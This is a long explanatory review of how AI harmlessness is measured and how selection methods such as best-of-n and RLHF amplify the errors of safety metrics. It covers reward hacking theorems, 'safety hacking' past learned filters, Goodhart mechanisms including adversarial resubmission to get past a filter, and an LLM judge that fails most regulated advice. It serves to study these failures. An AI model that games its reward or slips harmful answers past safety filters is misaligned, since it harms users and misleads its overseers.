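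Costs can also accumulate within an answer. Dai and colleagues applied the cost once, at the last token, and their annotators had judged complete answers. A method such as InferenceGuard, which scores unfinished text and adds up the results, needs a further assumption about what the total means. If the costs were scores of the kind described above, five passages that each scored 2 would use up as much of a safety budget as one passage that scored 10. But there is no reason to think that five passages that are each probably harmful do the same damage as one that is almost certainly harmful.

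*Safe RLHF* covers only single exchanges, and measuring harm over a whole conversation is a larger version of the same problem. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended interaction by adding up discounted costs. Discounting keeps the total finite, but it gives harm in the fortieth exchange less weight than equal harm in the first, even though the person is hurt just as much.

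A judge can recognise some harms only by knowing the history. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares the answers of AI agents with and without memories of earlier tasks, in settings such as a medical practice and a university registrar's office. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, a human annotator found 81 violations caused by the memory. A cost model that scores each exchange separately lacks the information needed to recognise them.

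### Severity and likelihood

Some harms are grave but very hard to bring about, and others are milder but easy. Annotators who rank answers by harmlessness have to weigh severity against likelihood in their heads, and two of them may do it differently. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose an explicit rule:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the response.

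A language model rates severity from 1 (low) to 5 (catastrophic). It also rates "execution cost" from 1 to 5, based on the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk that the act would involve. The probability falls as execution cost rises. People checked a sample of the execution cost ratings.

Chen and colleagues object that common safety tests treat all non-refusals as equally dangerous. They compared the harmful prompts in four popular benchmarks with those in two large collections of real conversations. The real prompts had average execution costs of 1.35 and 1.13, and the benchmark prompts averaged about 1.47 times as much. The benchmarks therefore overrepresent acts that few people could carry out. A developer who optimises for them might improve the score considerably while barely changing how the model handles the requests users make most often.

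This is a good argument about which prompts to test, but the formula is harder to defend. Suppose one answer has severity 5 and a 1 per cent chance of being carried out, and another has severity 2 and a 50 per cent chance. Their expected harms are 0.05 and 1, so the second looks 20 times worse. But the severity levels are only ranks. If level 5 stood for a million deaths and level 2 for one serious injury, the expected harms would be 10,000 and 0.5 even if we counted a death as no worse than an injury, and the order would reverse. Someone has to decide how many assaults are as bad as one catastrophe, and multiplying by ranks on a five-point scale leaves that decision implicit. The probability is also hard to estimate for acts that nobody has carried out.

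The formula would handle the paracetamol answer quite well in one respect, because taking two remedies together requires nothing extra and the likelihood is high. But the severity rater would still need to know what the remedies contained.

### Construct validity

Social scientists call something they measure but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalisation. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this framework to computer science. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs, and it has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that reliability concerns random errors and validity concerns systematic ones. Hiring more annotators averages out random errors, but it does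 not correct the result if they all overlook the same danger.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health programmes that use software to find the patients with the greatest care needs. Many of these systems predict the cost of a patient's care instead, because cost is easy to observe. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so even accurate cost predictions could select the wrong patients. In one model, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra help were Black, because Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs.

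Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several aspects, which apply readily to a safety score:

- **Content validity:** whether the measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. The 14 categories fall short wherever they leave out a harm.
- **Convergent validity:** whether the measure agrees with other valid measures of the same thing.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether it avoids measuring something else by accident.
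- **Predictive validity:** whether it predicts related facts in the world. For a cost model, this would mean checking whether answers with higher scores are followed by more injuries, losses or crimes.

They also stress that some constructs are contested, meaning that people define them in conflicting ways. Harm is surely one of these, so developers who appear to disagree about the technical design of a safety metric may be disagreeing about values.

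Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks measure abilities, so the percentages describe the field as a whole, not safety tests in particular. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. On 46 papers reviewed twice, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

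*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) provides more direct evidence about safety, covering 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in much the same order. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally did. Among safety benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, safety detection or bias, correlations within each label varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A developer who optimised for one "refusal" benchmark therefore could not expect to do well on another.

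The opposite worry is that safety benchmarks track general capabilities too closely. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues analysed dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and with the amount of computation used in training. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since more capable models may be safer in some ways. But capability also enables harm, such as helping to design a weapon, so optimising a metric that mostly tracks capability is risky.

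*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) complicates this finding. It examines benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Across 20 models, scores on a standard test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the safe and unsafe records. Their correlation with specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, was only 0.16. So whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on which score its users choose. Specificity is hardly the better choice, since a model that called every record safe would score perfectly on it. The small initial sample also misled the researchers, because the correlation with specificity was 0.85 across their first nine models.

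### Language models as judges

Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly ask a language model whether an answer is safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six such judges the same answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in response to 300 prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

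On the first set, pairs of judges agreed about safety 73.77 per cent of the time in English. Pairs would agree two-thirds of the time even if five judges passed every answer and the sixth failed every answer, and nobody could tell from those verdicts which answers were worse. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha was −0.04 on regulated advice and 0.60 on the prompts about violence and crime.

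One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caused some of the disagreement by failing most of the advice on the ground that a language model should not give it. That view of safety is defensible, though the other judges applied a different one. Other errors are harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an English answer that lacked warnings but failed its Hindi translation for lacking them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that this judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting what was missing, and the paracetamol answer was harmful because a warning was missing.

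The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. Other studies have compared judges with people and found more encouraging results. They include *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), on undesirable patterns in how AI systems treat users; *Chain of Risk* (2026), on models that reason before answering; and *SARSteer* (2025), on models that accept spoken input. *Remembering More, Risking More* includes a similar audit.

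| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 answers, each against one rule | 86.7% (between people: 88.9%) | not broken down here |
| *Chain of Risk* | severity from 1 to 5, in 80 samples | 86.7% on final answers (between people: 84.3%) | not broken down here |
| *SARSteer* | 500 answers, safe or unsafe | 90.8% | 43 false alarms, 3 misses |
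| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 answers by agents with memory | about 87% | 112 false alarms, 2 misses |

Judges in these tests agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and where the errors are known, nearly all were false alarms. The judges in *EUDAIMONIA* and *Chain of Risk* worked from specific rules or principles, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked only whether a response was safe. Specific rules probably make a judge more reliable, but they also let the people who write them decide what counts as harm.

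Of the 274 answers the judge passed in the *SARSteer* sample, people considered 3 unsafe (1.1 per cent). That is close to the 1 per cent in the first section's example of selecting for helpfulness. The sample was stratified, so the rate in ordinary use could differ.

### What people agree on

People agree on many clear cases, and a useful metric arguably needs to get only those right. The evidence partly supports this. In BeaverTails, chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer is safe is about 0.63, close to the 0.60 among automated judges on violence and crime. In these cases, the danger is usually visible in the text, and a developer who wants to block instructions for an assault has little reason to wait for a settled theory of harm.

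But some of this agreement is about easy cases. GPT-4o-mini mostly responded to the prompts about violence with refusals or standard disclaimers, so the judges were often agreeing only that the model had refused. BeaverTails compared human and automated evaluators and found that they disagreed more about models with weak safety training, which produced more unsafe answers. The clear cases are mainly overt requests for help with violence or crime that a model either refuses or plainly fulfils. Professional advice, missing warnings, contested political topics and choices between two bad answers are less clear. A system that ranks many drafts by their safety scores can discard the clearly harmful ones early, but it must then choose among drafts for which human judgements offer much less guidance.

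## What selection does to a metric's errors

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers from a chat assistant, and 500 of them are harmful. The safety metric catches 480 of the harmful answers and passes the other 20, along with all 9,500 harmless ones. It classifies 99.8 per cent of the answers correctly, more than any cost model or automated judge in the previous section. Of the 9,520 answers that pass, 20 are harmful, so one chosen at random has a 0.21 per cent chance of being harmful.

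Suppose that, as in the first section's example, the system returns the most helpful of n passing answers, and the harmful answers that the metric misses score highest on helpfulness. The chance of returning a harmful answer is then 1 − (1 − 0.0021)ⁿ. That is about 2 per cent at n = 10 and 19 per cent at n = 100, although every answer returned satisfies the metric.

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of passing answers were harmful, and a harmful result became more likely than not at 69 draws. Here, that takes 330 draws. Cutting the missed harm to about a fifth allows about five times as many draws before the risk reaches the same level.

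All of this depends on how the helpfulness score ranks the 20 missed answers. The table gives the chance of returning a harmful answer under four assumptions:

| Passing answers drawn (n) | Missed answers score highest | Missed answers lie evenly across the top tenth | Helpfulness is unrelated to harm | Missed answers score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.21% | practically 0 |
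| 100 | 19% | 2.1% | 0.21% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 2.1% | 0.21% | practically 0 |

If the missed answers score lowest for helpfulness, the system returns one only when every answer it has drawn is a missed one. Even two draws reduce the risk to about 4 in a million, so selecting for helpfulness compensates for the metric's errors. This could happen if most of the missed harm were bad advice and the reward model could tell good advice from bad. If the missed answers are full and fluent replies to dangerous requests, the first column is more accurate.

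One formula covers every column. Rank the passing answers by helpfulness, and let h(u) be the share of harmful answers at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The best of n independent draws lands at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the chance of harm is

H(n) = ∫ h(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and H(n) approaches the share of harmful answers among the very highest-scoring ones. A random audit estimates only the average of h, so the developer would learn more by sampling from the most helpful passing answers.

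### Missed harm among the top scorers

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this arrangement of a filter followed by a ranking. It uses "safety hacking" to mean that the system returns an answer that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. This differs slightly from metric hacking because it can happen with a single draw, before any optimisation. Metric hacking corresponds to a rise in the rate of safety hacking as n increases.

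Wachi and colleagues' main result compares harmless and harmful answers in the upper tail of the reward scores. It applies if, for some score t, the expected number of draws that pass the filter and score above t is at most a for harmless answers, where a is less than 1, and at least b for harmful ones. The system then returns a harmful answer with probability at least (1 − a)(1 − e⁻ᵇ), which is about 86 per cent when a = 0.1 and b = 3. If a can shrink towards zero while b grows without limit, the probability tends to 1. They also construct cases in which this happens even though the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

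Selection can favour harmful answers even when the reward model does not prefer them on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model was unbiased for both, but its errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers, which occasionally gave one of them a very high score. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

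The effect is smaller in real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, filtered the answers, and the helpfulness model from the *Safe RLHF* project ranked those that passed. They used a different classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, as a proxy for true harm. Safety hacking rose from 9.1 per cent at n = 1 to 13.4 per cent at n = 256.

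The researchers then replaced the reward model with one called Skywork and kept the answers, filter decisions and harm labels the same. The rate fell to 6.8 per cent at n = 256. With either reward model, the system had no safe passing answer to choose in 1.6 per cent of cases. The difference came from cases in which safe and unsafe answers had both passed and the unsafe one scored higher, which made up 11.7 per cent with the first reward model and 5.3 per cent with Skywork. A likely reason is that the first reward model learned from rankings of helpfulness alone.

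So the same filter, with the same mistakes, became less safe under selection with one reward model and safer with another, which means that testing a safety metric on its own does not test the whole system. The experiment used one classifier to catch another's errors, so these figures exclude any harm that both missed.

The starting rate of 9.1 per cent is also far above the 0.21 per cent in the worked example, probably in large part because of the choice of prompts. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes 9,500 of the assistant's 10,000 answers harmful, and the metric still catches 96 per cent of them. The 380 it misses pass alongside only 500 harmless answers, so 43 per cent of passing answers are harmful before any selection, which an audit on everyday prompts would not reveal.

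### What staying close to the reference model buys

Developers often limit how far a system drifts from its reference model. The first section's upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be used to test whether staying close keeps a system safe. The bound is the average logarithm of the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the returned answers, and at n = 100 it is about 3.6 nats.

In the first column of the table, selection with a divergence of 3.6 nats from the passing answers raised the chance of harm from 0.21 per cent to 19 per cent. Another selection rule with the same divergence could raise it to 69 per cent. A system that returned only harmful answers that the metric had missed would have a divergence of 6.2 nats, well below the 10 or so that OpenAI found usable in settings such as summarisation.

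The divergence is low because it averages over everything the system returns. Making a rare kind of answer 90 times more likely adds little to the divergence if most answers are still ordinary. A limit on KL divergence restrains typical behaviour much better than rare behaviour, and the harm that a good metric misses is rare.

Closeness provides some protection. Best-of-n cannot make a set of answers more than n times as likely as before, because the selected answer can be in the set only if at least one of the n draws is. With 0.21 per cent missed harm, the chance of harm at n = 100 therefore cannot exceed 21 per cent, however the helpfulness score ranks the answers. If only one passing answer in a million were harmful, the limit would be 1 in 10,000, which might be acceptable. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below one in a million, an auditor would need to check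 about three million random passing answers with a reliable test for harm and find none harmful.

A developer who stays close to the reference model also gives up less than one might expect. Beirami and colleagues show that, judged by the score used for selection, the best-of-n answer beats a single fresh answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91 per cent at n = 10 and 99 per cent at n = 100. Going from 10 to 100 draws adds at most eight percentage points to this win rate, but it adds 17 points to the chance of harm in the worst column of the table.

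### Minimising the metric or working up to its limit

In the worked example, the metric only set a limit. If the system instead returned the answer with the best safety score, the same errors could have very different consequences.

Suppose the metric gives each answer a harm score, with a limit of 10, and the 20 harmful answers it misses score between 9 and 10 while every harmless answer scores less than 9. A system that draws two passing answers and returns the one with the lower harm score does harm about 4 times in a million. If the missed answers score highest on helpfulness, a system that returns the more helpful of the two does harm 0.42 per cent of the time, which is about a thousand times as often even though the metric's errors are the same.

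Minimising the metric gives no such protection against a blind spot. The paracetamol answer in the first section scored 2, so minimisation would select it if the harmless answers to that question scored higher. The dangerous errors are therefore harmful answers with very low scores when a system minimises the metric, and any harmful answers that score within the limit when it optimises something else.

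InferenceGuard keeps an answer's total cost under a limit, so it chooses between two answers under that limit, say with costs of 9.9 and 1, purely on helpfulness. If the most helpful answers also tend to be riskier, the search will often finish close to the limit, where a cost model's mistakes are usually most common. Minimising the cost would avoid that region, but the safest answer to most questions is probably a polite refusal, and a system that always refused would be useless.

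### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that weaken the link between a measure and the goal it is meant to represent. Several can operate at once.

The **regressional** effect arises because selecting for a good score also selects for errors that make the score look good. Suppose a cost model's score is true harm plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If a system returns the lowest-scoring of 100 answers, its score is on average about 3.5 units below the mean, where one unit is the standard deviation of true harm. Its true harm is only about 1.8 units below the mean, and error accounts for the other half of the apparent improvement. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly benign here, since true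 harm still falls as the system chooses from more answers, but errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can be much worse.

In the **extremal** case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can break down at extreme values. A cost model trained on ordinary answers about medicines might learn that less detail means less danger, because details include doses and methods. That rule may work well for the answers annotators saw, but the lowest-cost draft of 500 may be a bare "Yes, that's fine", which omits the one warning the user needed. The learned rule was too simple in this example. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

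In the **causal** case, someone acts on a feature that had only been a sign of the goal. Careful answers tend to end with a safety notice, so a cost model may treat the notice as evidence of low harm. If the system selects drafts that already contain a notice, it will probably still favour careful ones. But if the developer's software adds the notice to every answer, the measured cost falls although the advice doesn't change, and the notice no longer distinguishes careful answers from careless ones.

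In the **adversarial** case, another party with different aims can exploit the metric. Someone who wants instructions for counterfeiting can submit randomised versions of the same request until an answer gets past the filter. Wachi and colleagues cite research in which such repeated attempts substantially increased attacks' success rate.

The 10,000-answer example has no attacker, but it resembles the adversarial case more than it resembles the other cases. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent selects for something tied to the error in the regulator's metric, and the regulator's selection then serves the agent's purpose. The helpfulness score is similarly tied to the safety metric's errors, although nobody intended it. A developer who asks only whether anyone has a motive to game the metric could overlook this.

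### The hacking threshold

If selection can help at first and do damage later, a developer will want to know where the change occurs. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the "hacking threshold". It is in effect the setting (such as the n in best-of-n) at which the true reward peaks.

Best-of-n shows why there can be a peak. Increasing n slightly moves probability from answers below a certain percentile of the proxy score to those above it. That percentile is e^(−1/n), which is the 37th at n = 1, the 90th at n = 10 and the 99th at n = 100. At small n, the change therefore mostly replaces poor answers with decent ones, and even a rough proxy is accurate enough to distinguish these. At large n, it replaces very high-scoring answers with even higher-scoring ones, so the outcome depends on whether the proxy ranks the highest-scoring answers correctly.

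In a toy example from the paper, the true reward at percentile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. With the maximum reward scaled to 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 or 13 (a divergence of about 1.6 nats), and falls to 0.27 at n = 100. Beyond n = 156, it does worse than no selection.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows the true reward at most one turning point, which leaves the four cases mentioned in the first section. The paper names them as follows:

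| Name in the paper | What happens to the true reward as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | it rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | it rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | it falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | it falls throughout |

The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but its first case is steady improvement. Whether hacking occurs depends on how the proxy ranks answers of different quality. In the 10,000-answer example, the missed answers are at the top of the helpfulness ranking, so the result is immediate decline.

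The theorem assumes that a higher setting shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues call such methods "greedy" in their conference slides. Best-of-n qualifies if the draws are independent and no two answers have the same score. So does their own variant, which draws a random number of candidates. The guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, which chooses among the candidates at random, favouring high scores. The theorem requires the true reward to be bounded but does not restrict its shape.

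That last condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 50th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 95th and 99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.24 at n = 1, 0.20 at n = 4, 0.54 at n = 40 and 0.13 at n = 200. The average falls, rises and falls again, with two turning points. The proof applies a classical result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

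For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward has no more than one peak or one trough along the proxy ranking. This is plausible for many proxies, but a developer would have to check it. Even if every prompt has a single peak, those peaks can come at different values of n, so the average over all prompts can have several. HedgeTune, the paper's method for locating the threshold, relies on a single peak.

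The paper also offers a rule for telling the four cases apart, based on whether the true reward is rising or falling at the very bottom and very top of the proxy ranking. The rule fails on the toy example, where the true reward is flat at the bottom and falling at the top. It classifies this as immediate decline, but the average true reward more than triples before it falls. The whole ranking matters, especially the part that best-of-n reaches at the values of n the developer intends to use.

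### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues supplied the best-known measurements in 2022, using the gold-model method described in the first section. They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β came from fitting the data. Roughly speaking, α describes how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors catch up. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain disappears at twice that value, which means four times the KL divergence.

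Khalaf and colleagues repeated this type of experiment in 2025 with a gold model trained on human preferences. A small open model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs. In half of the runs, they mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators. They ran each combination with four random seeds and tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

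The familiar rise and fall in true reward appeared even in some runs without wrong labels. It was more pronounced with wrong labels and clearer when the proxy had less training data. In other runs the true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. In a few it fell or stayed flat over small and medium values of n and then rose. With positive α and β, the 2022 formula allows only a rise followed by a fall, so the newer experiment confirms that this pattern is common but not that it is universal.

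More training data did not always help. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on many examples may appear early, so that the true reward declines at once, while a poorly trained proxy can produce a misleading gain at small n. A developer who tested only n = 4 might therefore prefer the poorly trained proxy, even though it fails at larger n.

The researchers also ran a controlled test with a deliberately damaged proxy. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top scorers only. When the reversal affected the top 5 per cent, a tuned version of soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by 10 per cent in expected reward from about n = 50. At n = 50, 92 per cent of draws contain at least one summary from the reversed group. The proxy was perfect for the other 95 per cent of summaries, but this made little difference because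 ordinary best-of-n usually returned one from the top 5 per cent.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are tests with known correct answers, so they need no gold model. Khalaf and colleagues report in their slides that less aggressive selection reduced reward hacking on these tests too, even with proxies of 8 billion parameters. But harmlessness is much harder to establish than correctness on an exam, and it has no comparable answer key.

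Theorists disagree about how much these failures count against best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) warns that increasing the number of candidates can make answers worse through reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a partial explanation for why the method works in practice. They argue that the choice of objective matters, and that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal if the aim is to win comparisons against the reference model. They agree that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking. A high win rate is a poor objective for safety, because a system can win 99 comparisons out of 100 and do serious harm in the other one.

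Most of this work concerns selecting once from a set of independent samples. InferenceGuard's beam search instead applies the same scores in several rounds of selection as it builds a long answer. Wachi and colleagues exclude such searches from their theorems. They suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores may amplify a filter's mistakes more than independent sampling does, but they have not measured this effect.

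## What theory says about unhackable metrics

A metric that works with best-of-4 sampling can fail with best-of-100, and changing the reward model can alter the result again. Developers could ignore these details if a metric stayed reliable however the system's behaviour changed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this property and proves that almost no metric has it.

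They compare policies. A language model is one policy, and the same model with best-of-100 is another. Write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

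The definition ignores ties. A score that gives every output the same value is unhackable because nothing can raise it, but it is useless. Ties matter for safety metrics that only set a limit. If every answer a system returns passes a filter, the pass rate stays at 100 per cent however much harm the answers do, and the definition does not count this as hacking.

### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy leaves out the kitchen, so it is [1, 1, 0].

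If the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, it has eight options, and the proxy is unhackable. Any change that improves the proxy gains the owner at least 1 and loses them at most 1, from a dirty kitchen, so the true reward may stay the same but cannot fall.

Small changes can make a proxy hackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, and the owner disagrees. Rounding off differences in value is also risky. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

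The original proxy is unhackable over the eight fixed choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose among them at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic and kitchen 90 per cent of the time and does nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first improves the proxy but cuts the true reward by almost half.

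The same thing happens with a safety filter that only passes or fails answers. Suppose three answers do 0, 4 and 10 units of harm, and the filter fails only the last. It never rates a more harmful answer above a less harmful one. But a system that always gives the middle answer always passes and does 4 units of harm per answer. A system that gives the harmless answer 90 per cent of the time and the worst answer 10 per cent of the time fails more often, but does an average of 1 unit of harm. A developer who maximises the pass rate would choose the first system, which does four times as much harm.

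### Why chance makes the definition so strict

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a developer allows all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

A simplified version of the argument allows policies that choose at random between other policies at the start and then stick with the choice. If a proxy is unhackable and not constant, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Mixing the two in different proportions gives every value in between. Suppose another policy has the same true reward as a mixture with 60 per cent of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with 70 per cent. Compared with the 65 per cent mixture, this policy has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two percentages must therefore agree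 for every policy, which makes the proxy the true reward on a different scale.

The full theorem also covers policies that make a new choice at every step, and it applies to any set of policies in which all the probabilities can vary slightly. A developer therefore can't avoid this result by excluding policies that have low proxy scores or act too randomly, because the probabilities can still vary slightly within the remaining set.

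If the developer can choose only from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, then a proxy exists that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. The proof constructs this proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. The construction is little use to a developer who doesn't know the true reward, but the result shows that the impossibility depends on which policies the optimiser can choose from.

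Best-of-n with n from 1 to 500 gives 500 policies. The average proxy reward rises with n, so the proxy is unhackable over these policies exactly when the true reward never falls as n increases. This condition is the first section's definition of safe optimisation, applied to a metric that the system optimises directly. The theorem allows for such a metric but rules out one that would stay safe under every method of selection.

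Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy with a low proxy score would do a lot of good, even if training is as unlikely to find that policy as a robot learning to wash dishes is to solve climate change. They note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

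### When a small training error is enough

A learned metric will never match true harm exactly, so developers need to know whether small errors have small consequences. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) considers a developer who trains a reward model until its average error on the training data is at most ε, and finds the policy that this model scores highest. The paper measures the damage as regret, the policy's shortfall in true reward on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to regret below some chosen limit.

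If the training data cover every possible action in every situation, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe, because a large error on any action would push the average error above ε. But the required ε depends on the rarest case. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one harmful answer with a true reward of 0 makes up a millionth of the training data. A reward model that overrates this answer by 1.1 adds only about a millionth to its average error, yet the optimiser will return the answer every time. Preventing this would require an average error of around a millionth, and a language model can write answers far rarer than this one.

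Different training data may not help either. Fluri and colleagues point out that harmful answers come in many styles, such as bomb-making instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the training data, however the developer mixes it. A reward model can overrate that style by 1.1 and keep its average error near 0.001, so no training distribution is safe if the developer accepts an average error of 0.01.

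A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model writes some harmful answer once in a million times, β is 0.1, and all other answers get the same reward. If the harmful answer's reward is 1.4 higher, it becomes as likely as all the others together. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF, where the reward model learns from comparisons. Their result applies if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect this to hold for real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

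These negative results all concern the worst reward model that the training error permits. Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box and do not estimate how likely it is to produce such a model. A network that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in English and French will probably penalise the cat emoji version too. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. The worst case seems more relevant to jailbreaks, because the people who write them search for inputs that training covered poorly.

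Limiting the amount of selection restores a useful guarantee. Best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, so if the reward model has an average error of ε on the reference model's answers, its average error on the selected answers is at most nε. The average true reward can then fall by at most (n + 1)ε, whatever the pattern of errors. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about a tenth of the full reward scale, which may be far too much if the scale includes disasters.

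### Errors with heavy tails

RLHF relies on a KL penalty to keep a model in the region where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works. It defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

The result depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

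A policy can raise its average proxy reward by returning answers with enormous errors very occasionally. Suppose it gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 1/t, and leaves the relative probabilities within each group as they were. This adds roughly 1 to the average error whatever t is, because the larger errors make up for the lower probability. The table gives the KL divergence this requires, in nats, for two error distributions:

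| Threshold t | Heavy tail: chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Light tail: chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero. The same argument works for a gain of 100 or a million, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy becomes almost indistinguishable from the reference model. With the light tail, any given gain requires a minimum divergence above zero.

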